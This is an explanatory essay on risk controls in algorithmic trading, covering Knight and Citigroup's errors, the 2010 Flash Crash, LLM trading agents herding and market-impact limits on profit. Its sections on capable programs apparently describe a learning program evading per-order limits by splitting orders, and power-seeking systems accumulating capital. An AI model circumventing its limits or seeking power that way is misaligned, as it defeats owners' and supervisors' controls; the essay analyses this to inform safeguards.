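The cap also has to cover orders that have not traded yet. Suppose the cap is $2 million, the position is $1.9 million and 50 open orders are worth $10,000 each. A check that counts only completed trades will allow another $10,000 order, since $1.91 million is below the cap. If every order then trades, the position reaches $2.41 million.

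Even a well-designed position cap does not limit every loss. A faulty program could buy $2 million of shares, sell them at a slightly lower price and start again. If each round lost 0.05%, or $1,000, a program completing one round a second would lose $2.7 million in 45 minutes without its position ever exceeding $2 million. Preventing this requires a separate cap on losses or trading volume.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

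Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a mistake that tested a much fuller set of limits. Two British regulators investigated, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets and firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of large financial firms.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

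The trader looked at one field on the screen to confirm the basket's value. That field depended on a price feed that was unavailable, so the software used a default price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields displayed the true value.

The order software had soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The mistaken basket set off 711 warnings of both kinds in a single window that displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. Another window then showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

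The FCA traced the basket through the rest of the firm's systems:

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended others after they began trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| These orders could still trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

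Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, a third of one per cent of the mistaken basket, and lost $48 million. A major index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket, but none capped its total value. One cancelled any order worth more than $2 billion in a single stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth as much as $698 billion and still pass that limit. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on a basket's total value, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole sale.

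Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic, when prices were unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

The execution algorithm also reduced the damage by spreading each sale over the day, which gave people about 14 minutes to notice the mistake. The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market fell, the replacement team called other desks and read news services to find the cause. The trader spotted an unexpected short position of $800 million and cancelled the basket. A second monitoring team sent a warning email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

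Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London within two weeks and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. The regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time. A test that followed an order through all of them could have exposed the missing controls.

### Current rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

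The Market Access Rule remains the main American requirement. FINRA is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Its *Market Access Rule* guidance lists regular tests of the controls, and these tests support the chief executive's annual certificate. Since a 2016 rule change, people at brokers who design or significantly modify trading algorithms have also had to register.

In the EU, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires firms to check orders before they reach the market. Firms must also have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes. The switch cannot reverse completed trades, so if Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

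ESMA's February 2026 guidance on these controls resulted from a review that followed the 2022 Nordic flash crash, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. Citigroup's mistaken sale hit several Nordic exchanges on the morning of the crash. The guidance is not binding, and firms do not have to explain departures from it, but CMS advises them to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

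The EU's definition of algorithmic trading excludes software that only chooses which exchange to send an order to, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Knight's router, SMARS, would probably fall within the definition because it also decided how to split each order.

British rules still closely resemble the EU's. Firms must set suitable trading limits, prevent mistaken orders, and test and monitor their systems. 11KBW (2024) reported that the Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA is now moving some standards inherited from the EU into its own rulebook, including those for trading venues. It expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

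Under these rules, each firm chooses its own numerical limits, including its maximum position. The American rule calls for "appropriate" limits, and the British rules call for controls suitable to the business. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, regardless of who caused it.

### Could a capable program work around its limits?

Trading firms have let software control enormous sums for years, and they continued after Knight showed how quickly it could lose them. This counts against one reason some people give for doubting that companies would ever put AI in charge of important decisions, which is that executives and investors have to answer for expensive mistakes.

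One reason firms can trust a trading program with money is that they put separate risk systems around it. Those systems are software too, but a rule such as a position cap is far easier to understand than a neural network. A programmer can read the rule and test every case that matters.

A program that learns could still find ways around a simple limit. Suppose a firm blocks any single order above $1 million. A program rewarded for profit might earn more with larger positions, and it might learn to place two orders of $600,000 instead of one of $1.2 million. It could do this without knowing why the limit exists or intending to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce whatever pattern of orders earned more.

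A program cannot get around a cap on its total position by splitting its orders. If the cap is $10 million, the program reaches it whether it sends ten large orders or a thousand small ones. The Market Access Rule requires such limits for each customer and for the whole firm. The cap can fail when the total leaves something out, such as a second account that nobody has connected to it. Citigroup's stock-by-stock limit had such a gap, and a learning program could find one through trial and error.

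Designers of LLM agents face the same problem, and some keep the limits separate from the model. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) checks every order against fixed limits outside the model's instructions. Other prototypes use a language model to translate a written risk policy into rules for the software. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that this adds unpredictability to a part of the system that should behave the same way every time.

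A limit also needs a safe response for when a program reaches it. Selling the position automatically can make a falling market worse if many programs hold the same stock. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends stopping the agent instead. It also recommends basing loss limits on data from the broker or exchange, so that false information given to the agent cannot disable the limits.

The other defence is that people watch the trades, and a program's owners can change its code, retrain it or turn it off if it starts to evade its limits. This is plausible when the evasion develops over days or weeks and leaves a visible pattern in the orders, but much less convincing when it happens within minutes. Neither Knight's program nor Citigroup's concealed its orders, yet Knight's senior staff could see the position growing and did not find the cause in time, and Citigroup's monitors did not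 recognise their own firm's orders.

### Why a malfunction differs from power-seeking

Knight's router used up the capital that allowed the firm to trade. A system seeking power would have reason to protect that capital for later use. It might still spend a lot, but on things it could keep using, such as computers or influence over people.

A large loss does not rule out power-seeking, since a power-seeking system could also make a bad trade. Knight's loss came from a fault in its code. The router repeated an instruction because its counter no longer worked, and it had no representation of Knight's capital. The engineers' repair made matters worse because they had misunderstood the fault.

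The controls that Knight lacked are designed mainly for accidents. They detect mistaken orders, oversized positions and rapid losses. They would not stop a program that made steady profits and stayed below its caps, whatever its objective.

Capital limits would still slow such a program down. Suppose it may use $10 million and earns 20% a year. If its owner removes the profits and keeps the limit fixed, it earns $20 million over ten years. If it can reinvest all its profits at the same return, it earns about $52 million. The fixed limit keeps the program from trading with its past profits, but it does not determine who can spend them once they leave the trading account.

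## The 2010 Flash Crash and what happens when many systems react together

A firm's risk limits cover only its own orders, so they cannot prevent a crash in which many firms' programs react to the same prices and to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

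### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their preliminary findings from May 2010, the main findings from 30 September and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011. The official account is in the main findings, which give all times in New York time.

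Share prices had been falling since the morning, partly because of worries about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. Outstanding buy orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using methods based on price and time as well as volume.

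High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, but after accumulating a combined 3,300 or so contracts, they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, but they traded nearly 140,000 in total, a third of the market's volume. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly trading with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investigators compared this to a game of hot potato. Bids in the order book had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in those few seconds.

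At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The control acts when pending orders would push the price too far at once. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest as the price recovered.

Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs paused automatically after large price moves, and staff had to decide whether the data was reliable and whether to resume trading. Some market makers widened the gap between their bids and offers, and others stopped quoting. Orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, which market makers posted at absurd prices only to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent, and a few other shares sold for $100,000.

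Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were 60% or more away from those at 2:40.

### How rising volume speeds up selling

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains the weakness in the fund company's program. The program's own selling raised trading volume, which made it sell faster. The strength of this feedback depends on how many times traders pass each contract on.

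Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. Each contract that the program sells leads to m trades within the same minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + ms, and in the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (10,000 + ms) = 900 + 0.09ms

The table starts with sales of 900 contracts and compares three values of m.

| Minute | Each contract trades once | Each contract trades 6 times | Each contract trades 16 times |
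|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 10,619 |

Whether sales level off depends on 0.09m, often called the loop gain, which is the number of extra contracts the program sells in the next minute for each contract it sells in this one. If the loop gain is below 1, sales level off at 900 / (1 − 0.09m), or 1,957 contracts a minute with six trades per contract. If it is above 1, which takes at least 12 trades per contract, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts or other traders stop reselling them.

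The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute in the 13 minutes before the pause, so its feedback did not grow out of control as in the last column. The example also leaves out price, but it shows why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency firms were trading the same contracts among themselves, which raised volume without adding investors who wanted to keep them. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have stopped the feedback.

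### The dispute over causes

The preliminary investigation had already singled out the fund company. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that, of the roughly 250 firms that traded the E-Mini between 2:00 and 3:00, regulators drew attention to one that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51. IFM (2011) noted that most of the traders with the largest positions both bought and sold.

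CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the official account. It pointed out that the fund company's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It described the sale as a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio on a day of bad economic news.

These figures are correct, but they understate the program's influence. Much of the volume came from intermediaries who sold almost as many contracts as they bought. According to the official findings, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45. The program's 35,000 were more than 40% of that. The exchange has a stronger case that the order was legitimate and that its own controls worked, since the five-second pause came just before the recovery.

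*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) examines the role of high-frequency firms using exchange records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. When prices fell, the most active high-frequency traders kept trading as they did on calm days, buying a little, soon selling it again and keeping their holdings small. This supports the official view that the selling pressure came from elsewhere, and it counts against the idea that these firms caused the crash by behaving unusually. Their ordinary behaviour still made the crash worse, because they competed with the fund company to sell to the few remaining buyers.

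*Rock around the Clock* (2014) used a simulated market to test whether high-frequency trading could be essential to such crashes. It defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. These crashes occurred repeatedly when the market contained both slow and fast traders, and never when it contained only slow ones. This makes the official account more plausible, but the result depends on the rules the simulated traders followed.

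Other researchers studied why buyers disappeared, and *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several of their explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued that order flow had become "toxic" before the crash, meaning that market makers risked steady losses because they were trading with people who knew more than they did. They measured this with an index based on imbalances between buying and selling. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed the result in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), where they found that the index peaked only after the crash.

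Cespa and Foucault offered a different explanation, which fits well with how the crash spread from futures to shares. Market makers in one asset learn from the prices of others. If the E-Mini becomes hard to trade, market makers in shares learn less from its price about what shares are worth, so they quote more cautiously. Share prices then become less informative for traders of the E-Mini.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. Other traders see a large group of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall. If they lower their own prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply and then cancel the sell orders.

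Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely traded. On 6 May these orders were worth about $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini's order book. He earned about $879,000 that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, on top of the four months he had already spent in prison.

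The guilty plea establishes that Sarao manipulated the market but is weak evidence that he caused the crash. He had switched off the program by about 2:41, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) tested the prosecutors' theory against detailed order data. It concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the official explanation of a large, badly executed sale in an already fragile market.

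The fund company's program remains the most convincing explanation for the crash because it accounts for the timing better than Sarao's orders or high-frequency trading do. Sarao's orders may have made the market more fragile, and high-frequency trading sped up the fall.

### Trading halts after 2010

The rules for halting the entire US stock market were not triggered on 6 May because they required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

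Regulators first introduced pauses for individual shares and banned stub quotes. Two longer-lasting measures took effect in 2013. One of them, called limit up-limit down, sets price bands for each share. For most large companies' shares, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. When quotes are stuck at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

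The other measure revised the circuit breakers for the whole market. They now measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, under the same condition |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China, and the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds that trade like shares. The bands prevented one-cent trades like those of 2010, but the pauses disrupted the pricing of funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper. With many of those shares paused, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell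 much further than their holdings.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% circuit breaker stopped the whole market on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The S&P 500 still closed 7.6% down on 9 March, 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March, but it never reached the 13% threshold for a second halt.

A pause works best at limiting the damage when prices have fallen because programs are reacting to each other, since it gives people time to notice that a share is cheap and place orders. It cannot stop a fall when investors have a lasting reason to sell. In March 2020 they were selling because of the pandemic, and they still had reason to sell after a fifteen-minute halt.

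### Large harm without any plan

The Flash Crash briefly removed hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of American companies. No program involved contained a representation of the crash or a plan to cause it. Each did roughly what its owner wanted. The fund company's program measured volume and sold contracts, and the high-frequency programs kept their holdings small.

No program kept any power after the crash. The fund company's program stopped once it had sold its 75,000 contracts, and the high-frequency programs returned to their usual small positions. The exchanges could undo the worst trades before the money changed hands, because American shares then took three days to settle. Sarao did intend to deceive other traders, but he was a person, and the authorities eventually traced and took his profits.

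As with Knight, the programs caused harm without seeking power. None of them resisted the five-second pause or tried to evade the cancellations. But checking each program for dangerous goals would miss the harm that many programs can cause by reacting to one another.

*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which every trading agent can pass an individual audit while the market as a whole becomes extremely fragile, because all the agents respond to common factors such as interest rates. Suppose each of 100 agents typically gains or loses $1 million a day. If their results are independent, most gains and losses cancel out and the group typically gains or loses about $10 million a day, but if they all move together, that figure rises to $100 million.

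### Would language models make the same mistakes?

LLM agents could be more alike than earlier trading programs because many would run on a few companies' models. They could also react in the same way to the same news article, including a false one.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared how seven language models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. More capable models were more alike in their non-corrective trading, meaning trades that do not push the price back towards that underlying value. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

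This similarity limits how much safety a market gains from using more models. If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the average error of N models is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

With independent models, ρ is 0 and eight models reduce the variance to 0.125. If ρ is 0.48, eight models reduce it only to about 0.55, and no number of models can bring it below 0.48. The study's data showed this kind of floor for combinations of two to eight models.

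Its scenarios do not show how agents would behave with real money, or after each has traded for months with different clients and tools. Agents can also hold positions that seem different enough to be safe in calm markets and still fail together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated firms whose agents had overlapping training data and similar objectives. The correlation between their positions was roughly the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of large losses at the same time rose from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in stressed ones. A supervisor who watched only the correlation would have missed this change.

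### A simulation of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect such similarities to a market crash. Kohli simulated wealth management agents that invest for ordinary clients. The agents read the market, choose investments, check the client's risk and trade. The simulated market contained 20 large American companies and drew its basic price movements from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022.

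Kohli divided the agents among five model providers by their share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. In the standard version, the agents managed 5% of the market's value. Half of them reduced their share holdings when volatility rose above a target, 30% halved a client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%, and some did both. Price impact grew with the square root of the agents' outstanding orders, so orders four times as large moved the price about twice as far.

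The agents' opinions were much less diverse than the number of clients would suggest. Kohli first measured concentration with H, the sum of the squared market shares, which was 0.66. Earlier research suggested that about 48% of the variation in a model's opinions was common to all providers, and Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions came from individual clients' circumstances. The effective number of independent decision-makers was then

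1 / (0.6 × [0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66]) ≈ 2

Millions of clients would therefore be equivalent to about two independent investors. Even if the market were split evenly among so many providers that H approached zero, the effective number would rise only to about 3.5.

To measure the danger of a crash, Kohli calculated how far the agents' own trading pushed down the index in the worst 1% of five-day periods:

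| Share of the market managed by agents | Fall caused by the agents |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

The fall was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

Spreading clients evenly over ten providers made almost no difference to these falls. An agent that prefers one company to another sells the second to buy the first, so shared opinions mostly moved money between shares. The index fell when automatic risk rules made many agents sell everything at once. Rising volatility triggered these sales, which pushed prices down further.

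This is the same kind of loop as in 2010, with prices in place of volume. In a simplified version of the model, an initial price fall grows to

initial fall / (1 − κ)

where κ (kappa) is the loop gain, here the further fall caused by each unit of price fall. A 1% fall becomes 2% if κ is 0.5, 5% if it is 0.8 and 20% if it is 0.95. In the full model κ stayed low, because the square-root rule made each additional sale move the price by less, so no runaway crash occurred in the realistic settings.

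Concentration mattered much more when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli made a single provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as false news or an attack on its data might do. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%.

Kohli also replayed historical crises with the agents added at 10% of the market, and they were dangerous mainly in fast crashes. In the 2020 crash, they deepened a 39.7% fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they made the low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and bought back in before prices reached the bottom.

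Three changes together cut the falls in the standard version by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. The agents spread each trade over five days, used different settings for their risk rules, and faced a cap on their combined trading when it became unusually heavy. In 2010, by contrast, the fund company sold everything in 20 minutes instead of spreading its sales over a longer period.

The simulation's exact numbers deserve little confidence. Its agents followed fixed rules and were not language models, and nobody yet has data on how language-model agents trade at scale. The simulation also leaves out investors who might deliberately buy when the agents sell, which could soften a crash, or sell ahead of them, which could make it worse. Many of the comparisons rest on only a few simulated histories. The finding about risk rules is more persuasive than the percentages because it follows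 from a simple mechanism and held under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the possibility that trading systems could have harmful objectives in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), Hall used the example of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal at everyone's expense. He was concerned that a deep neural network trained only to maximise profit might collude with others or destabilise the market.

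In 2010, the fund company gained nothing from the crash and sold many of its contracts at poor prices because of it. But a learning program could profit from a fall if it had bet on one, and training might then make it more likely to place whatever orders had worsened the fall, even if it lacked strategic awareness. Supervisors might see only ordinary sales.

In October 2025 Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By 12 November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

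Earlier in the year, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had described its work on these risks in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that the Bank was testing for herding that could amplify sales in a crisis.

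In a June 2026 speech to central bankers, *Agents of change*, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. The Bank of England was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets that could show which design features lead agents to herd.

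She also raised possible remedies. Designers might include public policy aims in an agent's objective, or authorities might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information or interact with each other. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee was concerned about payments and investment services as well as trading.

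Existing circuit breakers would work against LLM agents because they respond only to prices. A switch that stopped only faulty AI models would be harder to build, because authorities would need to know which orders came from which model and work out within minutes that the model was causing the problem. Either kind of halt would stop only trading, so an agent with permission to send payments or rent computers could still do so during the halt.

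## Why trading profits level off, and who turns them into power

A trading program that doubled its money every year would turn $1 million into more than $1 billion in ten years. No program can keep this up for long, even if its owner removes every risk limit, because its own trades move prices. The more money it puts into a trade, the less it earns on each dollar.

### The square-root law of market impact

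Trading firms split a large order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole order a metaorder. On average, a metaorder moves the price by about

Yσ√(Q/V)

- Q is the value of the metaorder.
- V is the value of all trading in the asset on a typical day.
- σ is the daily volatility, which is the typical size of a day's price move in per cent.
- Y is a number close to 1 that researchers estimate from data.

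This is the square-root law. Kohli's simulated market followed a similar rule.

Trading more slowly barely reduces an order's price impact. An order of a given size has essentially the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of market volume while it trades (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026, *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*). Slower trading helped much more in Almgren and Chriss's model, where selling in two equal blocks instead of one halved the expected cost.

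The trader pays less than the full price move on average, because the first purchases happen before most of the move. As the order trades, the price moves with the square root of the amount bought so far, so the average cost is two-thirds of the final move. If Y includes this factor of two-thirds, each dollar of the order costs Yσ√(Q/V).

### The most profitable size for a trade

Suppose a program forecasts that a share will rise by a fraction a, which is its edge. Buying Q dollars' worth should gain aQ before costs, so the expected profit is

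aQ − YσQ√(Q/V)

Doubling the order doubles the gain but multiplies the cost by about 2.8. Profit peaks when one more dollar adds as much to the cost as to the gain, which happens when

a = (3/2)Yσ√(Q/V)

Solving for Q gives the best size, Q*:

Q* = V × (2a / 3Yσ)²

At this size, market impact consumes two-thirds of the forecast gain and leaves a profit of aQ*/3.

Consider a share with $100 million of trading a day and a volatility of 2%. Y is 1 and the program's edge is 0.2%.

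| Order | Forecast gain | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200 | $63 | $137 |
| $444,444 | $889 | $593 | $296 |
| $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $4,000,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 | −$8,000 |

The most profitable order size is less than half a per cent of the day's trading volume. If the program finds one such opportunity a day in each of 1,000 stocks, and the opportunities are independent, it earns about $75 million a year.

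The program needs about $444 million to hold all these positions and earns $75 million a year, a return of roughly 17%. A second $444 million would earn nothing, because every position is already at its best size. If the program could reinvest its profits at 17%, its capital would grow to about $47 billion in 30 years. Because it earns the same $75 million each year instead, it ends up with about $2.7 billion.

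These amounts depend heavily on Y. If selling the shares later costs as much as buying them, Y is effectively 2 and the yearly profit falls to about $19 million. If Y is 0.56, two-thirds of the average estimate from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the yearly profit rises to about $240 million. In each case, the profit stops growing once the program has enough capital.

A better forecast raises the ceiling much more than extra capital does. Substituting Q* into the profit formula gives

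profit = 4a³V / (27Y²σ²)

Profit therefore grows with the cube of the edge. A 10% larger edge raises profit by a third, and doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight.

A program that always knew whether each share would rise or fall that day, but not how far, would have an edge of about 1.6%, the average move when volatility is 2%. That is eight times the earlier edge, and its yearly profit would be 512 times as large, or about $38 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because each order would be 28% of the day's trading and researchers have mostly tested the law on orders below 10%. Even so, market impact is much weaker protection against an extraordinary forecaster than against an ordinary one with a lot of money.

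### How good the evidence is

The strongest evidence comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Earlier studies had mostly used data from particular hedge funds, which might not have been typical. Sato and Kanazawa treated each unbroken run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one metaorder, then measured how quickly price impact grew with the metaorder's size.

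An exponent of 0.5 means that impact grows with the square root of the order's size, and an exponent of 1 means that it grows in proportion to the size. Across 2,299 measurements of individual shares, the average exponent was 0.489. Simulated data that followed an exact square root gave the same average, so the estimation method probably caused the small gap from 0.5. The 1,293 most active traders had an average exponent of 0.493, and the differences between them were about as large as chance would produce. These results give no evidence that any trader had an execution method that avoided the square-root law.

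*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on 178 days of US trading in Apple shares. A square root fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. This evidence is weaker because it covers only one company and because the public data did not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which orders belonged together.

*Co-impact* (2018) found that the law worked fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but not for smaller ones. One reason is that several investors often trade in the same direction at once, so a small order appears to cause a price move that larger orders helped to produce. The best order in the example is 0.44% of daily volume, within the range where the law works.

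Even within that range, the square root may not be the best curve. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that Zarinelli and colleagues fitted the data better with a formula based on two logarithms. A logarithm flattens more than a square root for large orders, which would raise the ceiling for a program with an unusually large edge. If impact grew in proportion to order size, profit would rise with the square of the edge instead of the cube. All these curves still have a most profitable size, because the cost per dollar keeps rising as orders grow.

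Researchers disagree about why the law holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes. One possibility is that other traders raise their prices because they think a buyer knows something. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) offers evidence for a more mechanical explanation. Its test scrambled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data and built artificial metaorders from different traders' orders. These also followed a square root, even though no single trader's plan or information had produced them.

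Bouchaud and his co-authors also favour a mechanical explanation, in which the size of an order matters because someone has to supply the shares it takes. If this is right, a cleverer program cannot avoid market impact just by hiding its identity or its reasons for trading.

### Competition for the same profits

In the example, only one program had spotted each opportunity. *Co-impact* found that when several investors trade the same share, the square-root law applies to their combined order. Each investor therefore pays for the price movement that the others cause.

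Suppose five firms have the same 0.2% forecast for the share in the example, and each places the order that maximizes its own profit given the other four firms' orders. Together they buy about $826,000 of shares, nearly twice as much as a single firm would. Their buying raises the price, leaving a total profit of about $150, or $30 per firm. A firm that had the forecast to itself would earn $296. With ten firms, each earns less than $9.

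The prize in a speed race is small. A firm that spots an outdated offer for 300 shares can buy only those 300 shares at the old price, however much capital it has. Aquilina and colleagues found that even a race more valuable than 90% of the others was worth only about £7, and that race profits came to £42 for every £1 million of total trading. Total profit can still grow if trading increases or races become more frequent.

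### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best-known example of a strategy that outgrew its market. The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance, where Robert Mercer worked, and Medallion began trading in 1988. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a history of Renaissance, put the fund's average return over the next three decades at 66% a year before fees.

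At that rate, $1 million would have grown to about $4 trillion in 30 years. The whole fund made a little over $100 billion in trading profits over that period.

Most of the difference comes from the fund's size. Renaissance closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by the end of 2005. For years it kept the fund at around $10 billion and regularly paid out the profits, mainly to current and former employees. A manager who could earn 66% on any amount of money would have no reason to limit the fund this way. Renaissance offered outsiders other funds that could invest more money, but these earned much lower returns. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76% before fees, while the firm's largest fund for outsiders lost about a fifth of its value.

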